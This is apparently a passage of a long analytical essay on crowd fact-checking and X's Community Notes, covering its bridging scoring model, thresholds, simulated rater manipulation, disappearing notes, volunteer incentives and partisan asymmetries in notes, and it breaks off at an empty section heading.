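Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review the research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and conclude that fairly small crowds can approximate fact-checkers' judgements. The review is a useful survey, but it is not an independent check on the experiment with Facebook's articles, because three of its four authors also ran that experiment.

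The Association for Psychological Science's review *Crowding Out Falsehoods* attributes the success of balanced crowds to biases that cancel, since Democrats and Republicans are each more likely to flag the other side's content as misleading. These biases may cancel in flagging. But if the two sides' errors were equal and opposite, and the professionals stood halfway between them, Democrats and Republicans would agree with the professionals equally often. They don't, so either the errors are unequal or the professionals are not in the middle.

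A crowd's apparent accuracy on the same articles can also depend on which experts researchers compare it with. *Two Fault Lines* cites a 2020 study by Bhuiyan and colleagues in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to those of journalism experts than to those of science experts.

More recent evidence points the same way but is less conclusive. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers' average truthfulness ratings rose with the verdicts of PolitiFact and of RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian fact-checking organisation, and that a second task gave much the same result. This shows that crowds pick up real information about truth, but they could still make many individual mistakes and fall short of a professional. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites Zhao and Naaman's finding that a crowd-checking project in Taiwan largely agreed with traditional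 fact-checkers, though such a comparison can cover only the claims that both had checked.

Much of the field has since moved from experiments to systems in use. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2022 to 2025, 13 of them about Community Notes. It excludes the experiments by Allen's and Godel's teams because neither tested a working system with public corrections, which is the right decision for a review of how systems perform in practice. But it also cites Allen and colleagues to support the claim that community fact-checking handles more posts and works faster, which an experiment with paid raters cannot establish.

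### What the experiments supplied

All three experiments gave the crowd help that a platform may not give it.

- Assigned articles: Allen's participants received theirs at random, and Godel's judged whatever was most popular that day. They had no chance to seek out articles that offended them. Resnick's participants could decide how many articles to rate, but the researchers limited each article to a set number of raters from each political group.
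- A rating from everyone: every article in Facebook's set received at least 79 ratings, however dull or difficult it was. An article that nobody cares to judge never appears in these results as a failure.
- Payment: Allen and colleagues paid each participant $2.25 and put the cost of a ten-person crowd at about 90 cents per article. Resnick and colleagues paid a dollar per rating when people had to search for evidence, so a crowd of four cost $4.
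- Political balance: researchers could draw equal numbers from each side after the ratings were in. This works tidily in the United States, where the two main parties are about the same size. Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere a majority might certify falsehoods about a minority.
- Separate judgement: participants did not see one another's ratings, and most saw nothing at all from other participants.
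- Suspect articles: Facebook's systems or the researchers had already narrowed the field. Imagine 1,000 ordinary posts of which 20 are false. A crowd that judged 80 per cent of both the true and the false posts correctly would catch 16 false ones and wrongly flag 196 true ones.

Jennifer Allen, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *Study: Crowds can wise up to fake news* (2021), "We haven't yet tested this in an environment where anyone can opt in." Martel and colleagues also list among the risks coordinated attacks and people's tendency to rate posts that are already getting attention.

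David Rand, the senior author of the experiment on Facebook's articles, was less worried about zealots than about "the problem that no one would do it". He called it "a classic public goods problem", in which everyone benefits when somebody identifies a false story, but the person who does the work gains little. Volunteers might also put in as little effort as possible, a concern that *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) raises about the people who rate notes on X.

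## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Researchers can balance a crowd politically because they ask participants which party they support. X doesn't have this information about the people who rate notes, and it can't choose who they are. If 40 conservatives and 10 liberals rate a note, a plain count of their votes mostly measures what conservatives think of it. Community Notes tries to correct for this by estimating each rater's viewpoint from their ratings of other notes.

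An early version of the programme used a plain count, in which a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse this. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that replaced it. Its eight authors all worked for Twitter, so their tests of the model are not independent, but other researchers have since rerun the model. X has since added several scoring models, and according to *Two Fault Lines*, they all share the same base.

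### The four parts of a rating

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the model records as 1, 0.5 and 0. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a constant that reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. Somebody who likes nearly every note has a high value, so their approval of any one note counts for little.
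- i_n is the note's general helpfulness, the part of its appeal that doesn't depend on the rater's viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint axis with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it absorbs the approval and dislike that come from taking sides.

A note can earn helpful status only through its intercept, i_n. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes gets a large factor, f_n, which doesn't count toward that status.

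The software adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones, without any information about who is on the left or the right. People who keep rating the same notes in the same way end up near each other. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared the resulting axis with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it lines up with left and right.

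Most notes have few ratings (the median was four in the pilot), so many different sets of numbers would fit the data about equally well. The software chooses between them by minimising

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (squares of μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (squares of f_u and f_n)

where each part is a sum over all ratings, raters or notes. The penalty on general helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model explains a rating by viewpoint wherever it can. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they would rather withhold a good note than show a bad one.

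### Two notes with the same approval

Suppose there are two camps of raters, one at +1 on the axis and the other at −1, all of average leniency. Let μ be 0.17, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, obtained from X's full data. A note needs a general helpfulness of at least 0.40. With the raters' positions held fixed, the formula gives these scores:

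| Note | Approval in first camp | Approval in second camp | Overall approval | General helpfulness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 80% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| C | 40 of 40 | Nobody rated it | 100% | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Notes A and B have the same overall approval, but only B reaches the threshold. For both, general helpfulness is almost exactly the average of the two camps' approval rates minus μ. Note A's is (100% + 0%) / 2 − 17%, or 0.33. Each camp counts equally however many of its members rate the note, so in this simple case the model balances the crowd politically, as researchers do by weighting.

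The unequal penalties keep note C from passing. Because only one camp rated it, the model can't separate the note's general helpfulness from its fit with that camp's viewpoint. The penalties lead the model to attribute one sixth of the note's appeal to general helpfulness and five sixths to viewpoint. With equal penalties, the split would be half and half, and note C would pass with about 0.41.

The threshold applies to an average, so a note can pass it even if most of one camp rejects the note. The common summary, that both sides must find a note helpful, is therefore only roughly right. For example, a note that everyone in the first camp and a quarter of the second found helpful would score about 0.45. X now also requires a note's position to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which blocks some notes like this. Whether it blocks this one depends on how far apart the camps are. The note would pass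 if the camps were at +1 and −1, because its position would be about 0.38, but it would stay hidden if they were at +0.5 and −0.5, because its position would be about 0.75.

### Filters and delays

The full procedure in *Birdwatch* fits the model twice:

1. Drop raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the model and give each note a provisional label: helpful at 0.40 or above, not helpful at −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" in between.
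3. Check each rater against these labels. At least 66 per cent of their early ratings of labelled notes must match. People who also write notes must have written at least five helpful ones for every unhelpful one.
4. Remove everyone who fails, fit the model again and assign the final labels.

In the pilot, the third step removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. This step used only the first few ratings of each note, made before anyone could look up the note's label and copy it. According to X's *Contributor Scores*, a later version of the filter gives more weight to people who are good at recognising which notes will appeal across viewpoints.

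This tests whether raters agree with each other, so somebody who is right when most people are wrong will fail it. *Two Fault Lines* mentions Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that such a system pushes minority raters towards the majority view, and that X should weight raters by how reliable they have proved to be. That would require a measure of reliability other than agreement, which is hard to find for claims that nobody has checked.

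X has added further safeguards. Raters can tag a note as incorrect, and if a surprisingly large share of those tags come from people who would not be expected to add them, the note must meet a higher threshold, according to X (2025). A newer check compares a note's score with the score it gets from randomly sampled raters, which makes it harder for an organised group to get a note shown. X also holds every note for at least 30 minutes after it qualifies. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status, X holds it for up to three hours while more ratings come in.

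### When agreement is evidence of truth

The rule selects for agreement across a divide, which should track the truth because it includes approval from people who had a reason to withhold it. People readily approve of notes that embarrass their opponents. Suppose a note corrects a left-wing politician, and right-wing raters approve of 95 per cent of accurate notes of this kind but also 80 per cent of wrong ones. A right-wing rater's approval then multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by only about 1.2. If left-wing raters approve of 50 per cent of the accurate notes and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, a left-wing rater's approval multiplies the odds by 5.

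A note that repeats a misconception shared by both sides can still pass easily, because the model treats whatever both sides agree on as helpfulness. The rule can also fail when only one side is right. If nearly everyone on one side rejects an accurate note, it stays hidden, because the rule treats it the same as propaganda that only one side likes.

Raters also judge helpfulness rather than truth. Wojcik and colleagues worried that accurate notes would fail because they were badly written or combative, and that weak ones would pass because they appealed to common assumptions. A study by Solovev and Pröllochs, cited in *Two Fault Lines*, is somewhat reassuring. The odds that a rater found a note helpful were 2.33 times higher when it linked to an outside source, and notes that linked to heavily biased sources on either side did worse. A link makes a note easier to check, though it doesn't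 guarantee that raters check it.

Twitter's own evidence came from surveys of its users. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed 7,387 people misleading tweets, some with notes and some without. Notes selected by the new kind of model made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22 per cent for notes selected by the old 84 per cent rule. The model also found notes with wider appeal, raising Republicans' ratings of the notes' helpfulness by about 10 percentage points compared with simpler selection methods, and Democrats' by about 3.

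The 41 per cent figure is probably too high. Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to choose between eight candidate algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly luck. In a second survey of 15,935 people, the notes reduced agreement by about 26 per cent. That survey also included notes that scored too low for public display, so luck may not explain all of the drop. Both figures measure persuasion, so a wrong note that convinced people a true tweet was false would score just as well as an accurate one that was equally persuasive.

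### How accurate the visible notes are

In the best-known check of the notes' accuracy, *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues, 2024), experts reviewed 205 notes and found 97 per cent of them accurate. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 94 to 99 per cent, which is still very good for unpaid volunteers.

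It is less clear how far the result extends to other subjects. Claims about vaccines are politically charged, but there is a large medical literature to check them against. There is often nothing comparable for checking a post about why a politician changed position or who fired a missile an hour ago. The rule may also be unusually selective with notes about vaccines. *Two Fault Lines* found that X publishes 9 per cent of notes about COVID and vaccines, compared with 27 per cent of notes about scams.

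A review of visible notes also leaves out the hidden ones, so it can't show how much the rule improves accuracy. If 95 per cent of the hidden vaccine notes were accurate too, the rule would explain little of the 97 per cent accuracy among visible ones, and it would be withholding many accurate notes. If only 60 per cent were accurate, the rule would be screening out many inaccurate notes. Reviewers would need to judge both visible and hidden notes, ideally without knowing which were which.

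An accurate note may also not belong on the post. Poynter (2024) published an analysis of a sample of notes from the day of the 2024 US election. Only 24 of them had earned helpful status, and eight of those were on posts that made no checkable claim. One of the most heavily annotated posts in the sample was a picture of a dog. The eight notes may all have been true, but they still count against the programme if its purpose is to correct false claims. However, 24 notes from one unusual day are too few to support a general figure.

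### How many good notes the rule withholds

Nobody can directly count the good notes that the rule wrongly hides, because that requires knowing which notes are good. Truong and colleagues got around this by simulating the notes and raters. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and position, and each rater a true leniency and position. They then generated ratings from X's own formula, with a little random noise, and ran X's code on those ratings to see whether it recovered the true values. A note counted as truly helpful if its true values met X's thresholds.

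When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes, and only 7 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful. But real raters see only a small fraction of the notes. In the main simulations, 10,750 raters gave about 1.8 million ratings to 20,000 notes, less than 1 per cent of the possible pairs, and the ratings were spread as unevenly as on X. The algorithm then withheld a large share of the helpful notes. Truong and colleagues say in one place that this share was above 40 per cent under all conditions, and in another that it was 30 to 40 per cent under the most favourable conditions.

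Differences between raters made this worse. The share withheld rose above 80 per cent when some raters were far more lenient than others. It also rose when people mostly rated notes from their own side, and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. In a simulation with highly polarised notes but unpolarised raters, an odd combination, almost 80 per cent of the published notes were unhelpful. *Two Fault Lines* reports that the busier raters on X do form two political camps, and in the simulations polarised raters reduced the share of published notes that were unhelpful.

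These error rates count a near miss as a complete failure. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as unhelpful and one with 0.41 as helpful, although no reader could tell them apart. Under favourable conditions, the notes that the algorithm published were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than the ones it should have published. But the hidden notes were on average about 53 per cent more helpful than they would have been with perfect sorting. The simulations therefore suggest that the published notes are nearly as good as they should be, but that many good notes are not shown. Wojcik and colleagues said they preferred to err in this direction, though perhaps not this far.

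Truong and colleagues also added dishonest raters who marked down helpful notes on purpose. When they all targeted one side, they could hide 90 per cent of its helpful notes while making up 5 to 19 per cent of all raters. The lower figures applied when the honest raters were polarised or chose notes by side. The other side's notes were hardly affected, so the damage would look like political bias.

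The dishonest raters in the simulation always knew which notes were truly helpful, which real ones don't. Recruiting five per cent of X's raters would also take more than 50,000 people. On the other hand, the simulated honest raters behaved exactly as X's model assumes, with a single viewpoint axis and no other prejudices. Truong and colleagues describe this as the most basic test the algorithm ought to pass, and real raters are presumably harder to model.

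### Notes that lose their status

A note can first appear with a score right at the threshold, and the software keeps recalculating that score as ratings arrive. If the score falls below the threshold, the note disappears from the post. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that became visible between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2 per cent) later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or came from a verified user or someone with many followers, and less likely if it was about science or the economy.

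Publication changes how people rate a note. Chuai and colleagues compared ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 17 per cent for notes that lasted and by 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more positive, but those who usually disagreed became more negative, especially about notes that later disappeared.

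Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. They base this partly on earlier work, including the vaccine review, that found visible notes to be accurate. That work is a weak basis for judging notes on every subject, and the 30 per cent that disappear may well be worse than the rest. The researchers also reran X's algorithm without the ratings of people who usually disagreed with a note's author, and the scores of the vanished notes rose the most. But removing a note's harshest critics, whose approval the bridging rule is meant to obtain, would raise its score whether or not those critics were right.

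Some notes would disappear even if nobody rated strategically. Suppose a note's score would settle at 0.35 if everybody rated it, but early estimates have a standard error of 0.1 because they rest on few ratings. At any one check, the note then has about a 31 per cent chance of scoring above 0.40. The software checks repeatedly, so the note will probably appear at some point. Once more ratings reduce the standard error to 0.03, that chance falls to about 5 per cent, and the note disappears. Chuai and colleagues' figures do not separate this effect from polarisation.

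X's delays seem aimed at the same problem, since its documentation says they reduce the number of notes that appear briefly and then disappear. The data in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* end in July 2024, before X updated the system in March 2025, so the 30 per cent figure may no longer hold.

Some people organise campaigns against notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that gained helpful status within about three hours. The author of the post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on another platform to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its status. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals. The appeal may have caused the note to lose its status, but nearly a third of visible notes were disappearing anyway, so one case isn't enough to tell.

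Honest raters can have a large effect too, if they are active enough. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 visible notes, 4,587 (3 per cent) lost their helpful status. Thousands of notes were therefore close enough to the threshold for ten people's ratings to decide whether they were shown, though this doesn't mean that those ten people were wrong about the notes or working together.

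### A second line of disagreement

The model places everyone on a single axis, but people's disagreements aren't always between left and right. Two conservatives, for example, may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second axis in 2022, but it improved predictions only slightly, so they left it out to keep the model from fitting noise in what was then a small dataset.

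*Two Fault Lines*, which appeared in September 2026, repeats the test with far more data. It fits the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. To see how many axes the data support, it also hides 2 per cent of the ratings in a later, smaller release and measures how well the model predicts them:

| Viewpoint axes | Prediction error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
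| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second axis reduces the error by 6 per cent, and the third hardly reduces it further. In the same analysis, a second axis did not reduce the error when the ratings were shuffled at random, so the gain is not simply a result of giving the model more numbers to adjust.

Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, while notes about immigration, which divide left from right more than any others, lie close to its centre. *Two Fault Lines* interprets the axis as trust in institutions. This is plausible, but nobody asked the raters about trust, and part of the axis may reflect region or language. The evidence that raters have a second kind of viewpoint is stronger than the evidence for what that viewpoint is. When the model learned raters' positions from eight other topics, a second dimension still improved its predictions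 of how they would rate notes about COVID and Ukraine.

Notes that split people on the second axis rarely become visible. Among notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the centre of this axis and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Adding the second axis to X's one-axis model would not publish more of these divisive notes under the present rule, because the two-axis model gives them similarly low scores for general helpfulness. It would, however, show that one group likes them and another does not, whereas the one-axis model treats them as notes that few people like much.

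X could require agreement across both divides, which would hide even more notes, or accept agreement across either one, which would show more. For example, a note might cite a health agency's figures, and people who trust the agency might find it helpful whatever their politics, while people who distrust it do not. Hiding the note would prevent a mistake if the agency is wrong, but if the agency is right, it would deprive readers of a good correction, including the readers who most need it. X cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the agency is right.

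### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold would show more of the good notes that are now withheld, but also more bad ones. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes, of which 800 are accurate and 200 are wrong or one-sided. Scores average 0.30 for the accurate notes and 0.05 for the others, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Threshold | Accurate notes shown | Bad notes shown | Accurate share of visible notes |
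|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 247 | 8 | 97% |
| 0.30 | 400 | 21 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 553 | 45 | 92% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.20 more than doubles the number of accurate notes shown, but it multiplies the number of bad ones by more than five. About 11 per cent of the added notes are bad, compared with 3 per cent of those already visible. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever higher-scoring notes tend to be better. The accuracy of the notes people see today therefore overstates the accuracy of those a lower threshold would add.

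A bad note could do more damage than an ordinary false reply because it appears directly under a post, apparently endorsed by people who usually disagree with each other. X says its staff cannot edit notes, so the company has no quick way to correct one.

The strongest defence of the high threshold is that it protects trust in the notes. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) argue in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, a submission from the research organisation ISD to Meta's Oversight Board, that people across the political spectrum trust the notes partly because so few controversial ones appear. They warn that this trust could erode if X showed notes more often, and a note that readers distrust may not correct anything. The higher helpfulness ratings from Republicans in Twitter's survey are consistent with this. But the survey compared two ways of selecting notes and did not test whether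 showing more of them would reduce trust, so the warning remains a reasonable conjecture.

The high threshold hides a larger share of notes on divisive subjects. In a year of data, de la Fuente and colleagues found that roughly half of the visible notes were on lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate, well-sourced notes about political events often stayed hidden. *Two Fault Lines* found that X published under 7 per cent of notes about immigration or about Israel and Gaza, about a quarter of the rate for scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the design leaves polarising content with too few notes, particularly around elections. A false claim about an election may well matter more than one about a film star, but the rule does not take this into account.

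Notes also take time to reach a high threshold. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who led the project, names slowness as one of the problems with older methods that the notes were supposed to solve. X has been looking for ways to relax the rule without abandoning it. It has experimented with early previews of notes that have strongly positive first ratings from people with different perspectives. In November 2025 it also began testing a scoring method that it said could surface many more helpful notes, and showed the additional notes to a random group of users. Because the group was random, comparing its members' trust in the notes with other users' trust would directly test the warning about trust.

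## Who rates notes, and which claims they leave alone

Under any scoring rule, a note needs enough ratings before it can be shown. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers seven months up to March 2026, found that the vast majority of notes on X never received enough. Unlike the paid participants in the experiments on news articles, people on X choose which notes to rate, if any.

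### Why so few people do the work

Rating notes is a case of the public goods problem that worried David Rand, because a visible note benefits everybody who sees the post, whether or not they helped. Suppose a note needs 50 raters who each spend two minutes on it, and it then spares 10,000 readers a minute of confusion each. The raters spend 100 minutes to save 10,000, so the work is well worth doing. But each rater gives up two minutes and gets back at most one, which they would get anyway if somebody else did the rating. Somebody else usually could, because the scoring formula treats two experienced raters with the same leniency and viewpoint as interchangeable. *The Laziness of the Crowd* points out that this creates a strong incentive to leave the job to others.

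The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a simple version of this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people gains b if at least one of them does a job, but a volunteer loses c by doing it. A volunteer therefore ends up with b − c, while someone who stays away gets b unless everyone else stays away too. If people choose at random, all with the same chance of volunteering, and nobody can do better by changing their plan, the two options must have the same average payoff. The chance that all the others stay away is then c/b, and the chance that nobody does the job is (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

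| People who could check the claim | Nobody checks it, if c is a tenth of b | Nobody checks it, if c is half of b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 8% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% |

Adding people makes neglect more likely because each person relies more on the others. Increasing the effort required to act makes neglect much more likely, even in a very large crowd.

Nudo and colleagues count about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025. Raters' own small share of the benefit cannot explain that many ratings, so they must get something else from rating, such as the satisfaction of seeing a falsehood corrected. The theory is more useful for predicting which notes they will skip. If a hard note takes ten times as long to judge as an easy one and is no more satisfying, volunteers will tend to choose the easy one.

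### Vaccine claims that are hard to check

Morgan Wack, Patrick Warren and Mustafa Alam tested this prediction in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (March 2026). They collected posts about COVID vaccines that contributors had called misleading in notes proposed between January 2024 and June 2025. They recruited 382 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Two of these people, chosen at random, read each post without seeing any notes and rated from one to five how believable the claim was and how difficult it would be to fact-check. The researchers dropped posts that neither person thought made a claim about vaccine safety. Of the 2,250 that remained, 155 (6.9 per cent) had a visible note.

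Posts that people judged hardest to check had a visible note 5.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those they judged easiest. Contributors wrote notes for hard and easy claims at the same rate, so the difference arose after the notes were written. The leading note on a post received 69 ratings on average, and about 6.5 fewer for each extra point of difficulty. The rating counts exclude posts whose notes nobody rated, which are the clearest cases of neglect.

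Claims that were harder to check were also more believable. Believability averaged 1.7 out of 5 for the claims people thought easiest to check and 2.8 for those they thought hardest. This is the most worrying part of the result, since a plausible falsehood presumably misleads more people than an absurd one. Claims that were both plausible and hard to check had a visible note 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for claims that were easy to check.

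This second pair of figures uses a different unit from the first. The 5.0 and 9.3 per cent count individual judgements, so a post that two people judged counts twice and can appear as both easy and hard. The 4.6 and 10.5 per cent count each post once, by the average of its scores. Wack and colleagues also broke down the individual judgements by plausibility:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
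| Not at all believable | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| At least moderately believable | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Difficulty makes more difference here than plausibility. If anything, raters seem to neglect plausible claims mainly because they are harder to check.

Some of these percentages rest on very few cases. Only about 200 judgements gave the highest difficulty score, so the 5.0 per cent represents about ten of them, and the 4.6 per cent of plausible, hard posts is 23 posts out of 496. The trend across all the judgements is better supported. After allowing for a post's likes and reposts and its author's followers, each extra point of difficulty reduced the odds of a visible note by 19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 29).

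### Is it laziness?

The two people who judged each post hardly agreed about it. Only about 7.5 per cent of the variation in difficulty scores came from differences between posts, and the rest came from differences between people or from chance. Wack and colleagues reply that random error in a measurement makes a real relationship look weaker, so their estimates should be too low. They are right in this case, because they assigned posts to respondents at random, and a respondent's habit of calling things difficult cannot predict which posts have notes. Something about the posts themselves must explain the trend, but the poor agreement makes it hard to know what. It also means that the label "hard to check" reflects little more than two people's opinions of any single post.

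The shortage of ratings is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a note attracts ratings faster once the public can see it, as Chuai and colleagues found. If becoming visible brought a note 300 extra ratings (an invented figure), a gap of four percentage points in visibility would by itself produce a gap of 12 ratings, nearly half of the about 26 that separate the easiest claims from the hardest. Counting only the ratings a note received before its status was first decided would avoid this problem.

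Each point of difficulty was associated with about 9 per cent fewer helpful ratings but only 4 per cent fewer unhelpful ones. Both should have fallen in the same proportion if difficulty had put off all raters equally, so the missing raters were disproportionately those who would have approved.

Weaker notes could explain this. The leading notes on hard claims averaged 3.5 links, compared with 4.0 for easy ones, and raters complained more often that the notes on hard claims missed key points. An honest rater has good reason not to approve an incomplete note. Wack and colleagues argue that effort is still the underlying cause, because hard claims are harder to write about, and that ratings drop much more than quality does. But a note can also be incomplete because the evidence is incomplete, however much effort people put in.

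Hard claims are about half as likely as easy ones to have a visible note, and a difference in how many are true doesn't seem to explain the gap. Wack and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4.1 check every post using web searches, and passed the doubtful cases to GPT-5. The models rated 18 per cent of the easy posts as true, 15 per cent of the middling ones and 21 per cent of the hard ones. If these ratings are right, the share of posts not rated true falls only from 82 to 79 per cent between easy and hard claims, far too little to account for the drop in notes. However, the models were less confident about hard posts, so their ratings are least reliable for those.

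The study is observational, and hard claims may differ from easy ones in ways that likes and followers do not capture. Notes about COVID often divide people by what *Two Fault Lines* interprets as trust in institutions. If the hard claims are those that depend on whether to believe a health agency, the bridging rule would withhold their notes however much effort raters made. The sample also excludes posts that users had deleted by August 2025. People sometimes delete a post after a note appears on it, so the true correction rates were probably somewhat higher, by an amount that might differ between easy and hard claims.

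Vaccine claims that look hard to check are probably less likely to get a visible note. One plausible but unproven explanation is that raters avoid the effort. An experiment could settle this by giving a random selection of raters a short summary of the evidence and measuring whether they then rated more notes on hard claims. Even if raters do avoid the effort, "laziness" is an unkind word for volunteers who skip what they cannot judge. Someone who would only guess adds nothing to a vote, so the crowd loses accuracy only if the people who stay away could have found the answer.

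Vaccines may not be typical either. Wack and colleagues chose them as a hard test of their idea because they reasoned that people care enough about the subject to make an effort. They expect worse neglect in areas such as finance. But neglect could also be worse for vaccines than for other subjects, since assessing vaccine claims often requires some medical knowledge.

### Points for matching the outcome

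Since September 2022, contributors have had a score called Rating Impact, which rises when their rating matches a note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. So Wack and colleagues aren't quite right that there is "no mechanism for rating ratings". New contributors need a score of five before they can write notes, which gives them a reason to rate. But the score rewards them for predicting outcomes, and rating a note that never gets a definite status adds nothing to it. Anyone who wants to start writing quickly is better off rating notes that are obviously good or bad, which makes the neglect of difficult ones worse.

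In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the score makes people conform. They reran X's model week by week on ratings from June 2022 to May 2023. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and the raters still on that side moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people who had rated both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. People also wrote fewer notes on controversial subjects than on others.

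The timing makes these changes hard to attribute to the score. Alimohammadi and colleagues divide their data at 1 October 2022. That month, Twitter began showing notes to everyone in the United States and Elon Musk bought the company, and either event could have changed who took part and what they rated. The correlation would also fall if people began to judge notes more on their merits and less by side, because their viewpoint would then predict their ratings less well. Conformity and fairness are hard to tell apart in these data, though the retreat from controversial subjects fits conformity better.

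### Checking the other side

Political dislike gives people a stronger reason to check. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2022) found that contributors to the early Birdwatch pilot mostly challenged posts by their political opponents and rated notes from their own side as more helpful. According to MIT Sloan, Martel called partisanship "a good incentive for people to fact-check content". Annoying an opponent is a private reward for contributing to a public good, and contributors get it only by doing the work.

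Contributors with a motive to find fault can still check posts accurately, and these mostly did. The researchers had professional fact-checkers review 57 of the posts that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed with the contributors on 86 per cent of them. With so few posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 75 to 93 per cent. The test is also generous, since one professional's agreement is enough even if the others disagree.

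Note writers who mainly check the other side's posts will miss some false claims. If both sides are equally active, they will cover a good deal between them, but neither has a partisan reason to check a false claim that both like. If one side is larger or angrier, the other side's posts get more scrutiny. Partisan selection has not faded since the pilot. In data up to June 2026, *Two Fault Lines* finds that note writers' own positions correlate with those of their notes at 0.54 on the left–right axis and 0.36 on the second axis.

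In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) analysed 218,382 notes in English from January 2023 to June 2024. They inferred the political side of each post's author, mainly from the accounts that person followed. About 60 per cent of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans, or 1.5 for every one on a post by a Democrat. Notes on Republicans' posts also earned helpful status more often, at 10.4 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent for notes on Democrats' posts. Together, these differences gave Republicans 2.3 times as many visible notes as Democrats. The imbalance was largest for health, where 82 per cent of the visible notes were on Republicans' posts.

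The result matters politically because Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had accused professional fact-checkers of bias against Republicans. If the users' verdicts show the same pattern, bias among fact-checkers is a less convincing explanation for the earlier findings, though there are other explanations to rule out.

Renault and colleagues found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", although the gap had narrowed since Musk bought the company. The partisan difference therefore isn't explained by Republicans posting more, at least for posts in general.

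Another possibility is that Democrats are overrepresented among contributors. Renault and colleagues answer that the bridging rule should then make the imbalance smaller among visible notes than among proposed ones, whereas it grew from 1.5 to 2.3. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because bridging corrects for bias in how people judge notes and can't correct for posts that nobody looked at. If each party's supporters published 1,000 misleading posts, and contributors wrote good notes on 600 of the Republican ones and 400 of the Democratic ones, a neutral rule that passed half of the good notes would show 300 and 200, leaving the imbalance at 1.5.

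The growth of the imbalance needs a further explanation, which could be the quality of the notes. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts and 13 became visible, so many were presumably frivolous or partisan. If Republican contributors wrote more notes of that kind and Democratic contributors wrote more serious ones, the visible notes would favour Democrats even if both sides' posts were equally misleading. There is no direct evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that Republicans on X shared more misleading posts in this period. That agrees with earlier studies that used other methods, and it is probably at least part of the answer. But Renault and colleagues' claim that the asymmetry "cannot be attributed to political bias on the part of raters" is stronger than their data allow.

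### A busy minority

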